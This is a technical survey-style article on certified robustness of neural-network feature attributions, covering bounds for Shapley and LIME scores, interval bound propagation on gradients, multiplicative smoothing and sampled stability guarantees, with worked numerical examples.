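
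Center smoothing, an earlier general technique, also failed to give a useful bound. When Wang and Kong applied it to smoothed gradients on MNIST, its upper bounds on 1 minus the cosine similarity ranged from 1.2 to 2.0, loose enough for the attribution to point in a completely different direction.

### Explainers that remove features

SHAP, LIME and RISE calculate feature scores from the model's outputs when some features are removed, without using gradients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that such scores can't change abruptly if the model's output doesn't.

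Their bound assumes that the output changes by at most L times the size of the input change. Suppose the explainer replaces removed features with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features. The replacements are then the same for x and x′, so each output with features removed also changes by at most Lε. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, and can change by at most 2Lε. With d features, the whole attribution therefore moves by at most

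‖A(x′) − A(x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d·Lε.

The same limit applies to leave-one-out scores, which compare the full output with the output with one feature removed. RISE averages outputs without subtracting, so its factor is √d instead of 2√d.

The two-sensor alarm has L = 1. When its readings drift from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, the Shapley values with a baseline of zero change from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). The attribution moves by 0.014, which is within the bound of 0.040. The same drift moves the gradient by 1.41. A certificate for gradients has to limit how fast the gradient changes, whereas the bound for Shapley values only has to limit how fast the output changes.

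A third way to remove a feature is to draw replacements that fit the remaining features. If one sensor reads 1.00 and the two usually agree, the replacement for the other will be close to 1.00. The replacements now depend on the input, which adds a term to the bound. L becomes L + 2BC, where B is the largest absolute output and C limits how quickly the distribution of replacements can change. For two standardised Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives

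C = ½·√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)).

A correlation of 0.5 gives a C of 0.58, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 5.0. The bound grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to a loose inequality in their proof, because the attributions in their experiment changed far less than the bound allows.

The bound also depends on how an explainer combines the outputs. The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value but weights all sets of features equally. Lin and colleagues show that it is the most stable choice within a broad class as measured by the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the calculation can increase the length of the vector of outputs. Their main theorem still gives it a factor of 2√d, but combining its spectral norm with the limit of Lε on each output reduces this to 2, regardless of the number of features.

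LIME has no single factor because it fits a weighted regression whose result depends on the weights. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are special cases of that regression, so the bound covers LIME when it uses the weights that produce them. The theorem also assumes exact scores, so a certificate for sampled SHAP or LIME scores would have to add a margin for sampling error.

### When the model changes

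Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound for two models, f and f′, that explain the same input:

‖A_f(x) − A_f′(x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d·‖f − f′‖.

When removed features are replaced with baseline values or values drawn from the data, ‖f − f′‖ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs over all inputs. If the replacements fit the remaining features, the maximum is taken over realistic inputs only.

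In the earlier example, two sensors always agree in the recorded data, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. With a baseline of zero and readings of 1.00, the Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. With fitted replacements, each sensor's reading can be inferred from the other's, so the two sensors get equal scores under both models. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with two logistic regressions that used different copies of a duplicated feature. The attributions were nearly identical with fitted replacements but could differ greatly with the other two methods.

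Fitted replacements therefore protect against hidden changes to the model but give a weaker guarantee against changes to the input. They can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use, such as sensor 2 in the example, which receives half the credit.

The bound could be useful for a compressed copy of a network. Suppose an engineer divides an image into 49 patches and can prove that compression changes no output by more than 0.001. The Shapley attribution then moves by at most 0.014. If the explainer replaces patches with baseline values, however, the proof has to cover every input the explainer might create, including images with most patches blanked out.

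Lin and colleagues also randomised the layers of trained networks one after another. On a dataset of wine ratings, the correlation between attributions before and after randomisation fell to nearly zero for removal-based methods but stayed around 0.5 for integrated gradients. They present this as a consequence of their theorem, but the theorem only sets an upper limit on how much attributions can change, so it doesn't guarantee that they will change.

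### How tight the removal bounds are

In practice, a useful value of L is hard to get. Multiplying limits for the individual layers gives a valid value, but usually a very large one, and Lin and colleagues note that computing L precisely takes a lot of computation for realistic networks. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, each Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so the attribution can't move by more than 2√d. The bound improves on that limit only if Lε is below 1.

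The only numerical check of the input bound used a logistic regression with four features, for which L is easy to calculate. All the observed changes were well below the bound. For neural networks, Lin and colleagues instead tested the theory's prediction that a lower L makes attributions steadier. They trained networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and tends to lower L, and then perturbed the inputs at random. Stronger weight decay made the attributions steadier on the wine data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although it could reduce accuracy on the ImageNet subset. These results support the theory but don't certify any of the networks. Lin and colleagues call their bounds "overly conservative" in many cases and suggest using local limits instead of a single L for all inputs.

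### One number per image

In Wang and Kong's 2023 experiments, networks whose attributions kept their ranking better under attack also tended to have smaller bounds on the angle. Because the bound is a single number, an engineer could use it to compare two networks without inspecting thousands of heat maps.

Anani and colleagues object that such bounds miss the stability of individual pixels, give the user nothing to view, and can depend too much on a few unstable pixels. For example, suppose 100 pixels in a map have a score of 1 and the rest have 0. A guaranteed cosine of 0.92 allows 15 of the 100 pixels to drop to 0. Alternatively, it allows one pixel that scored 0 to rise to 4.2, which would make it by far the most important pixel on the map.

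A map can also look unstable on this measure when its highlighted pixels keep their scores. If one background pixel can jump to a score of 10 while every other pixel, including the 100 highlighted ones, stays fixed, the worst cosine is 0.71.

A limit on distance is somewhat easier to interpret, because no single score can move by more than the limit. In the same map, removing nine highlighted pixels moves the attribution by exactly 3. Given a certified distance of 3, a doctor would therefore know that at most nine of the 100 pixels can drop to zero, but not which ones. A top-K certificate has the same limitation.

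## Bounding gradients by passing intervals through the network

The bound for Shapley values needs one constant L that holds for every input, and smoothing certificates treat the network as a black box. A certifier that reads the network's weights can calculate how far each score can move around one particular input. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

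At (1, 0.5) the units receive 1.5 and 0.5, so both are on. The first adds (2, −1) to the gradient and the second adds (1, 1), which makes the attribution (3, 0).

### The distance to the first switch

The gradient stays at (3, 0) until a unit switches off. If neither feature changes by more than ε, the first unit's input changes by at most 3ε and the second's by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.1, the units still receive at least 1.2 and 0.3, so the attribution can't change. The second unit switches off first, at ε = 0.25, or at an l2 distance of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35.

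*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calculates this distance for deep networks from each unit's input and gradient. The distance is exact for the region where the same units stay on, but the gradient may stay constant over a larger region. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its gradient is constant even though both units switch at zero.

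These regions are tiny in ordinary networks. For a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy, Lee and colleagues found a median l2 radius of 0.0006, and three quarters of the test images had a radius of 0.0013 or less. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image by 0.0039, so for most images the certified region contains no other image that an ordinary image file can store.

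Lee and colleagues enlarged the regions by penalising units that are close to switching or have steep gradients. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy and to 0.0297 at 97% accuracy. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained similar digits, such as 1s and 7s. All images in a region share the same gradient for any given class score, so part of the added stability came from gradient maps that no longer differ between these digits.

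The method needs the gradient of every unit. For an MNIST image, this takes 785 forward passes, which can run in parallel. Lee and colleagues found that the certificates took too much computation for an 18-layer network on photographs with 268,203 values each, so they used sampling instead.

### Carrying a box forward and back

Wicker and colleagues allow units to switch. They replace the input with a box and calculate a range for every quantity in the network. For a layer with weights W and biases b, a box with centre c and radius r becomes a box with

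centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each range.

In the example with ε = 0.3, the first unit's input lies in [0.6, 2.4] and the second's in [−0.1, 1.1]. The backward pass needs the slope of each unit, which is 1 if the whole range is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the range includes zero, the slope could be either, so the certifier uses the interval [0, 1]. The gradient is therefore

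1·(2, −1) + [0, 1]·(1, 1), which lies in [2, 3] × [−1, 0].

The gradient can only be (3, 0), when the second unit is on, or (2, −1), when it is off. An attacker can reach (2, −1) by moving the input to (0.7, 0.2). The box bounds each score separately, although switching the second unit changes both together, so it also contains (3, −1) and (2, 0), which no input produces.

The calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes. It involves no sampling, so the guarantee is deterministic, and it applies to the plain gradient of the network in use, whereas a smoothing certificate covers an average over noisy inputs.

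### Testing the box against an attack

Suppose a targeted attacker wants the attribution (0, 1), which would make the second feature look solely responsible, and succeeds if the mean squared error from that target is 1 or less. The certifier finds the point in the box closest to the target by moving each coordinate of the target to the nearest end of its range. That point is (2, 0), with an error of 2.5, so the attack can't succeed. The closest gradient that can occur is (2, −1), with an error of 4, so the certificate is correct but understates the margin.

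An untargeted attacker only wants to move the attribution as far as possible, so the certifier takes the corner of the box furthest from the original attribution. In the example, this corner is (2, −1), at an error of 1 from (3, 0). The bound is exact because the attacker can reach that corner.

Wicker and colleagues also describe a test for cosine similarity, but their method contains an error. A lower limit on the cosine requires dividing the smallest possible dot product by the largest possible lengths, and they divide by the smallest. For the example box, this gives a lower limit of 1, although the cosine between (2, −1) and (3, 0) is 0.89. Dividing by the largest length gives a valid limit of 0.63.

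### Intervals on the weights

The same method can keep the input fixed and let each weight w vary between w − γ|w| and w + γ|w|. Suppose the four weights inside the two ReLUs can each change by up to 10%. Both units stay on, but the weight changes alone can move the gradient anywhere in [2.7, 3.3] × [−0.2, 0.2].

The backward pass must now multiply one range by another. For ranges with centres a and b and radii r and s, Wicker and colleagues use

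ab ± (|a|s + r|b| + rs).

If both numbers lie between 1 and 3, the formula gives −1 to 9, while the true range is 1 to 9. The formula is exact when one range is centred on zero and the other is not, and usually loose otherwise. Wicker and colleagues consider it exact except in the first case. The bounds are still sound, but they can be too wide to show whether a score is positive or negative.

The tests cover changes of up to 2.5% in each weight, but routine compression can change some weights by more. For example, rounding weights to 127 steps on either side of zero can move each one by about 0.4% of the largest weight. That is more than 2.5% of any weight smaller than about a sixth of the largest.

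### Why the boxes widen with depth

Each layer produces a new box and discards the connections between its coordinates. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this affects the outputs of networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the narrowest possible box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, but passing boxes through one layer at a time gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The first radius can be smaller because multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets positive and negative terms cancel.

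If each layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), two layers in a row double both numbers, so the true radius doubles, but the interval calculation quadruples it. After ten layers the box is 32 times too wide, and after twenty it is 1,024 times too wide. Mao and colleagues show that in randomly initialised networks the bounds loosen exponentially with depth and polynomially with width.

This loosens the gradient bounds twice. As the ranges widen in the forward pass, more of them include zero, and each range that includes zero makes a slope uncertain. The backward pass then multiplies these slopes through the layers in reverse and loses the cancellations again. If no range includes zero, the gradient of a class score is exact at any depth.

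The interval calculation can give a loose range for a single score even in a shallow network. In the two-unit example with ε = 0.6, either unit can switch off, and the calculation puts the first score between 0 and 3. But no input in that box switches off both units, so the score never falls below 1.

Exact solvers that use mixed-integer programming, which treats each unit's on or off state as a variable, avoid this loss. Wicker and colleagues consider them infeasible for their largest networks, which have just over half a million parameters. Their method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and its bounds become too loose to be useful for architectures such as VGG-16.

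### Training for narrow boxes

The width of each score's range, δᵢ, is differentiable, so an engineer can add it to the training loss:

ordinary loss + α·Σδᵢ.

The penalty is zero when the gradient is constant throughout the box, so it pushes the network to behave linearly around each training example. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Wicker and colleagues enlarged the training box until the classifier's decision boundary became a straight line. A linear classifier has a perfectly stable gradient but can't separate the dataset's two classes, which are shaped like interlocking half-moons.

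Mao and colleagues' analysis helps explain why networks with tight bounds are less accurate. The layer-by-layer box is as narrow as possible only if the terms summed to give each entry of W₂W₁ all have the same sign. If every weight is non-zero and the product is a 100 by 100 matrix, this condition leaves only 199 of its 10,000 entries with signs that can be chosen freely. Training on interval bounds pushes networks toward this condition, which raises certified robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. These results concern outputs, but the backward pass multiplies the same matrices.

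Wicker and colleagues tested their method on two financial datasets, handwritten digits and three sets of small medical images.

| Dataset | Reported loss of accuracy | Result with certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | None | The only certified robustness among the methods compared |
| German Credit | None | The only certified robustness among the methods compared |
| MNIST | 2% for each 0.01 added to the training radius | Fully connected network certified against the chosen targets for every possible image |
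| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 5% | Strong certificates for input and weight changes |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 3% | Non-trivial certificates; none for the ordinary network |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 20% | Share of certified inputs up from 0% to 73% |

The paper gives most certified rates only as bars in charts. The caption that mentions 73% refers to DermaMNIST, but the 20% loss of accuracy in the same caption matches the text on BloodMNIST.

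For the financial data, the attacker tried to put gender among the five features with the largest gradients. Wicker and colleagues also made some models biased by altering their training labels. The sensitive feature received a larger share of the total gradient in the networks with certified training than in the others, which made the bias easier to see.

For the images, the attacker tried to move the explanation to a 5 by 5 square near a corner. The medical networks were trained with a radius of 0.01 and tested with a radius of 0.025, which allows each value to change by about six grey levels. For a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, this allows an l2 change of up to 1.2, twelve times the 0.10 radius of the pixel-by-pixel certificates. But those certificates covered images with 64 times as many values.

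The corner attack counts as successful if the mean squared error is at most 0.04, but this error depends on the scale of the scores. If a map gives every pixel in the square a score of 3 and all others 0, its error from a target with scores of 1 in the square is 0.13. Unless the scores are rescaled first, the attack counts as failed, although a viewer would see exactly the square the attacker wanted.

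The untargeted MNIST test is also lenient. It compares the length of the furthest attribution in the box with the length of the original and sets the threshold for their ratio at 2. An attribution with every sign reversed has a ratio of 1 and would pass.

On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network resisted most attacks on its explanations, but its score ranges were too wide for a useful certificate, with an average width of 10.2. Interval training that protected only the predictions reduced the average width to 0.026, and Wicker and colleagues report that training on the gradient ranges reduced it by another two orders of magnitude. Some of this reduction may come from smaller gradients, because the widths are not measured relative to the size of the scores.

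Levine and colleagues found that training against attacks on predictions did little to protect explanations. Interval training may protect them better because it tightens the bounds. Mao and colleagues saw little tightening from methods that don't use intervals.

Explanations can sometimes be certified without certified training. In a smaller MNIST test with a radius of 0.0125, penalising large gradients also produced some certified explanations, though fewer than training on the ranges.

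### Tighter bounds and larger networks

Other bounding methods keep more information than a box. *RecurJac* (2018) calculates limits for every entry of the gradient recursively and avoids some worst-case assumptions when an entry's sign is already known. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats the gradient calculation as an extension of the network and bounds it with linear functions instead of constants. It also uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. In the two-unit example with ε = 0.3, one split on the second unit leaves the two exact gradients, (3, 0) and (2, −1), and the targeted test then gives the true error of 4. Splitting on every uncertain unit would double the number of cases with each unit, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

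Both papers use these bounds to limit the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the output can change. But a certificate of attribution stability requires the range of each entry in the gradient.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to Shapley values. An exact calculation has to cover every set of features, and 64 features form more than 10¹⁹ sets. The method represents a set by a mask with a 1 for each included feature and a 0 for each excluded one. An undecided feature gets the interval [0, 1], and a verifier bounds the network's output for all the corresponding sets at once. If the bounds are too wide, the method fixes one more feature as included or excluded and repeats the calculation.

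For a convolutional MNIST network with the image divided into 64 patches, this gave the exact Shapley values for an example image in 34 seconds. The bounds met long before the method had tried every set, because the output was constant across many sets. On tabular data, Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for up to 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, they bounded each value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but they couldn't get tight bounds on three datasets with fewer features.

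These bounds apply to the Shapley values at one fixed input. They could remove the sampling error from a stability certificate like the one Lin and colleagues derived. In principle, a verifier could also replace the input with a box and bound the values across a neighbourhood, though the extra uncertainty would loosen the bounds.

Researchers have verified much larger networks when certifying attention weights, which determine how strongly a language model draws on each token in its context. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) certifies whether the most-attended token stays the same under small changes to the vectors that represent the words. It uses polynomial sets that record when several quantities depend on the same change, so more terms can cancel than with boxes.

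Earlier research identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, as detectors of repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005 per value, one head kept its top token on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. The second head was already less consistent, showing the expected pattern on 36 of the unchanged sentences. With changes of up to 0.002, neither head could be certified on any sentence.

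The guarantees for deeper layers are weaker. Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by a linear function and multiply the largest sampled error by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 cases, but this method does not prove a bound on the error. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks and random sampling found no failure in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The changes were also far smaller than replacing a word. In their calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

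## Certifying how widely one explanation holds

The certificates described so far limit how much an attribution can change. Other guarantees apply to one fixed explanation, such as the claim that 49 patches of a photograph are enough for a network to recognise a turtle. They specify how many other patches can be added, or how far the input can change, before that claim fails.

### Adding features to an explanation

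Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, turn an attribution into a mask α, a list with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for every other feature. The selected features are usually the top 25%. The classifier f then receives the masked input x ⊙ α, which keeps the selected features and has zeros everywhere else. The explanation is hard stable with radius r if

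f(x ⊙ α′) and f(x ⊙ α) give the same class for every α′ that adds at most r features to α.

In one of the paper's examples, a vision transformer gives a photograph a 98.72% probability of showing a goldfish. When the network is given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, the probability is still 95.86%. Adding one more patch lowers it to 30.24% and changes the prediction to "axolotl", so this explanation isn't hard stable even for r = 1. In a chest X-ray example, one extra patch raises the predicted probability of pneumonia from 29.56% to 50.05%.

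Hard stability compares one masked input with another, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation reproduces the prediction for the full image. If the network classifies the selected patches of a turtle photograph as a coral reef, and still does after a few more patches are restored, the explanation is hard stable for the wrong class. Xue and colleagues therefore also check that the full image x and the masked image x ⊙ α get the same class, a property they call consistency. The explanation's size also matters, because a mask that selects every feature is always stable.

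A related property, decremental stability, holds if the selected features still support the prediction after up to r unselected features are removed from the full image.

### Averaging over random masks

Xue and colleagues obtain a provable radius by smoothing the classifier. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), averages the classifier's output over randomly masked copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Adding one feature to the explanation changes a copy only if that copy's mask keeps the feature, which happens with probability λ. A class probability can't change by more than 1, so its average changes by at most λ. Adding r features changes the average by at most rλ.

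The limit rλ makes λ the smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant for changes to the mask. If the top class has an average probability g_A and the runner-up g_B, the first can fall by rλ while the second rises by rλ. The certified radius is therefore

r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ).

With λ = 1/8 and averages of 0.85 and 0.05, the radius is 3.2, so adding any three features can't change the prediction. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is one feature for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8.

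Like Gaussian smoothing, MuS works with any network. But adding Gaussian noise to the mask would make some of its zeros nonzero, so the classifier would receive traces of features that the explanation left out. MuS instead multiplies the mask by a random mask, which keeps every zero at zero.

Masking features independently would make the exact average impractical to compute, since 64 patches have 2⁶⁴ possible masks. However, the proof requires only that each feature be kept with probability λ, not that the features be independent. Xue and colleagues give each feature a fixed offset between 0 and 1, add the same random shift to all the offsets, wrap the results around at 1, and keep the features whose result is at most λ. With 64 equally spaced shifts there are only 64 masks, and for λ = 1/8 each feature appears in exactly eight of them. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact average,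 so the certificate is deterministic.

Stronger guarantees require a smaller λ, which lowers the network's accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments, Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches and selected 16 of them as the explanation. With λ = 1/8, each masked copy of the explanation keeps only two patches on average. They fine-tuned a separate network on masked images for each λ, but accuracy still fell as λ decreased, especially for ResNet50. Vision transformers and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy. In their conclusion, Xue and colleagues described the loss as small. Two years later, in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote that the small values of λ that give better guarantees significantly reduce accuracy. Xue and Wong co-wrote both papers.

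The certified radii are also small. Four patches cover about 6% of an image, but when Xue and colleagues attacked 250 images, even adding patches that covered up to half of the input often failed to change the prediction. The true radius lies between these two figures.

For radii this small, an engineer could test every possible addition. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 213,053 ways to add up to four of the others. Checking them all would give the exact answer for the original classifier, with no loss of accuracy. MuS uses 64 runs of the network, so its main advantage at these radii is speed.

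The certificate can also guide the choice of features. Xue and colleagues added features in order of their attribution scores until the explanation was consistent and had a radius of at least 1 for both additions and removals. Ranking by SHAP tended to require the fewest features and ranking by the plain gradient the most, though many of the differences were too small to be decisive.

### How often the prediction survives

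Jin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a frequency. The stability rate τ_r is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one of the possible additions of up to r features is chosen uniformly at random:

τ_r = Pr[ f(x ⊙ α′) gives the same class as f(x ⊙ α) ].

Soft stability measures the share of possible additions to an explanation that leave the model's prediction unchanged. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability, because no addition changes the prediction. Two explanations that both fail the hard test can still be compared by their rates. In an example on DebugML, the research group's blog, LIME and SHAP select similar-looking parts of the same image, but when up to two patches are added, the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

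The stability certification algorithm (SCA) estimates the rate by sampling. It draws N random additions, runs the classifier on each and counts how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires 150 samples. Reducing the margin ε to 0.01 raises the number of samples, N, to about 15,000. N does not depend on the size of the network or the number of features. The guarantee applies to the original classifier.

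A draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* includes an example using a photograph of a cardoon. The prediction stayed the same in 96.7% of 150 samples with up to four added patches, so the true rate is at least 86.7% with 90% confidence. An exact binomial calculation raises the lower limit to about 93%.

SCA gives every possible addition the same chance of selection, so the rate mostly reflects large additions, which far outnumber small ones. In the main ImageNet experiments, each image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49. For r = 3, about 98% of the possible additions contain exactly three patches. If adding one particular patch always changed the prediction and no other addition did, τ₃ would still be 98%, because only 2% of the additions include that patch.

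The effect reverses for large r. A random subset of the 147 unselected patches typically contains about 73, and almost never more than 90. A rate for r = 100 therefore mostly describes additions of 60 to 85 patches, and raising r further barely changes it. Jin and colleagues mention instead calculating a separate rate for each exact number of added features and taking the lowest. This would prevent the many mid-sized additions from hiding a low rate at another size.

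### The comparison on images and tweets

Jin and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class, and 10,653 short texts from six TweetEval tasks, including irony and hate speech detection. The classifiers were a vision transformer, two ResNets and RoBERTa. Five explainers, one of them a random baseline, each selected 25% of the features, and SCA used 150 samples per certificate.

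| | MuS | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | Smoothed | Original |
| Largest possible radius | 1 patch for λ = 1/2, 2 for λ = 1/4, 4 for λ = 1/8 | No fixed limit; tests included r = 100 |
| Quantity plotted at radius r | Share of inputs whose certificate covers every addition | Estimated share of additions that preserve the prediction |
| Strength of the guarantee | Holds for every addition | Within 0.1 of the true rate, with 90% confidence |

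The paper's plots show much higher values for SCA than for MuS, particularly on images. For RoBERTa, MuS was comparable at small radii, but only with heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8). Jin and colleagues conclude that SCA certifies more, but its curve shows the average stability rate, while the MuS curve shows the share of inputs that are hard-stable. Much of SCA's lead may come from this weaker guarantee. If 1% of the additions changed the prediction for each image, the average stability rate would be 99%, but no image would be hard-stable.

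SCA was more useful than MuS for comparing explainers, whose MuS certificates barely differed. On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. On RoBERTa, the stability rates were close together.

### What the sampled "hard" guarantee permits

Jin and colleagues also use SCA to certify what they call hard stability. If all N sampled additions preserve the prediction, and

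N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a random addition changes the prediction with probability at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.1, only 22 samples are necessary. A tolerance of 1% requires 230 at the same confidence.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is weaker than hard stability, which allows no exceptions. The table shows how many exceptions a 1% tolerance permits when 49 of 196 patches are selected. The last column assumes a computer that classifies 1,000 images per second.

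| Patches added, up to | Possible additions | Additions that may change the prediction | Time to check every addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 1 | 0.15 seconds |
| 2 | 10,879 | 108 | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 529,544 | 5,295 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 19,201,484 | 192,014 | 5.3 hours |

The 150 samples used in the experiments are too few to establish a 1% tolerance. Even if all 150 agree, the tolerance at 90% confidence is 1.5%, so about 8,100 additions of up to three patches could still be harmful. Ruling out even one harmful addition by random sampling would take about 1.2 million samples, more than twice the number of checks needed to test every addition.

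An engineer who needs hard stability should therefore check every possible addition of one, two or perhaps three patches. For larger additions, the engineer can estimate by sampling how often adding random patches changes the prediction, but someone who chooses patches deliberately may find a set that changes it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

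The stability rate also depends on what replaces the missing features. Jin and colleagues used square patches, set the missing ones to zero and always selected 25% of the patches. They list the choice of masking and threshold as a limitation.

### Why mild smoothing can help

SCA doesn't need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that a little random masking often raises the stability rate. They explain this by splitting the classifier's output into the contributions of different sets of features. Consider a model with two features and the output

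h = 0.2 + 0.3·[feature 1 is present] + 0.4·[features 1 and 2 are both present],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If random masking keeps each feature with probability λ = 0.8, the second term survives in 80% of the copies and the third in 64%. The smoothed output is therefore

0.2 + 0.24·[feature 1 is present] + 0.256·[features 1 and 2 are both present].

Masking multiplies the weight of a set of k features by λᵏ. Interactions among many features shrink fastest, and these interactions often make a prediction change abruptly when a feature is added.

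The theorem turns this into a bound on the stability rate. Let γ be the distance from the output to the decision boundary, and let Q be an average of the absolute weights that the added features can bring into play. Since the average change in the output is at most Q, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a change larger than γ to Q/γ. Smoothing reduces every relevant weight by at least a factor of λ, so the guaranteed stability rate rises from

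1 − Q/γ to 1 − λQ/γ.

If Q/γ is 0.2 and λ is 0.8, the lower limit rises from 80% to 84%. The actual rate may not rise, because the limit only guarantees a minimum.

The proof counts only the weights of sets made up entirely of added features, so it omits sets that combine added features with ones already selected. In the two-feature example, suppose the explanation selects feature 1. Adding feature 2 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, but the weight of 0.4 belongs to the set containing both features, so the published formula gives Q = 0, implying that the output cannot change. Including these mixed sets in Q corrects the bound and keeps the factor of λ.

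The theorem also uses the same γ before and after smoothing, although smoothing can move the output closer to the boundary. In the example, the output for feature 1 alone falls from 0.50 to 0.44. If the boundary is at 0.40, the margin shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, and a smaller weight can now change the prediction.

In experiments on 200 images and 200 texts, setting λ to 0.5 or higher generally improved the stability rate. The ResNets gained the most, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. These tests used randomly selected features, so they don't measure how much smoothing helps explanations from LIME or SHAP. Accuracy declined more gradually for the transformers than for the ResNets. Jin and colleagues attribute this difference to random masking during the transformers' training.

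### Finding the region where an explanation stays accurate

A loan officer might have a LIME explanation for one applicant and want to know whether it also describes the model's behaviour for similar applicants. Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the largest cube around an input x₀ in which the explanation remains accurate. They measure accuracy as fidelity,

1 − |g(x) − e(x)|,

where g is the model's output and e is the explanation from x₀ applied to another input x. For LIME, e is a linear function. The trust region is the largest cube in which fidelity never falls below a threshold θ.

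One explanation of the model g(x) = x² at x₀ = 1 is its tangent, e(x) = 2x − 1. The two differ by (x − 1)², so for θ = 0.75 the trust region runs from 0.5 to 1.5, a half-width of 0.5.

The search treats the model as a black box. It starts by testing a small cube and doubles the half-width if every query meets the threshold. After a failure, it tries the half-width midway between the last success and the failure. Starting from 0.2 in the example, an error-free test would accept 0.2 and 0.4, reject 0.8 and 0.6, and accept 0.5. Each new test only needs to sample the part of the new cube that lies outside the cube that has already passed.

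Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the queries:

- Uniform sampling spreads them evenly over the shell.
- Uniform incremental sampling picks random centres and samples around each one. Each round has more centres and fewer samples per centre.
- Adaptive incremental sampling also starts with random centres, but repeatedly drops the half whose samples had the highest fidelity and concentrates on the rest.

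The probabilistic guarantee depends on the unknown distribution of fidelity in the region. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate this distribution from the same queries and replace the unknown lowest fidelity with either the lowest they found or θ. If the queries all missed a small area of low fidelity, the estimate will miss it too, and the stated confidence will be too high.

They also derive a formula that doesn't need this distribution but holds only as the number of queries grows without limit. It puts the probability of being within ε of the worst value at

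(1 + s/ε)^(−d/2),

where d is the number of features and s is the difference between the two lowest fidelities found. If s is a tenth of ε, the result is 62% for 10 features but only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for 1,000.

### How well the trust regions held up

In one synthetic test, the model's output near the origin is the sum of all the features, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. With θ = 0.75, the true half-width is 1/d, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the three strategies returned average half-widths of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0009, compared with a true value of 0.001. They took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the task took 289 seconds. For 10 features and the same number of queries, uniform incremental sampling erred on the unsafe side, returning an average of 0.117 when the true value is 0.1.

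The close match for 1,000 features is hard to explain by uniform sampling alone. The explanation fails only where the features add up to more than 1 or less than −1. In a cube with twice the correct half-width, the sum of 1,000 random values has a standard deviation of only 0.037, and the chance that it passes those limits is at most about 10⁻⁵⁴. A test with ten thousand uniform queries would almost certainly find no failures and accept the cube. The reported 0.001 probably reflects how the search chose its next half-width after a failure in a much larger cube, and the match might not be as close for a different model.

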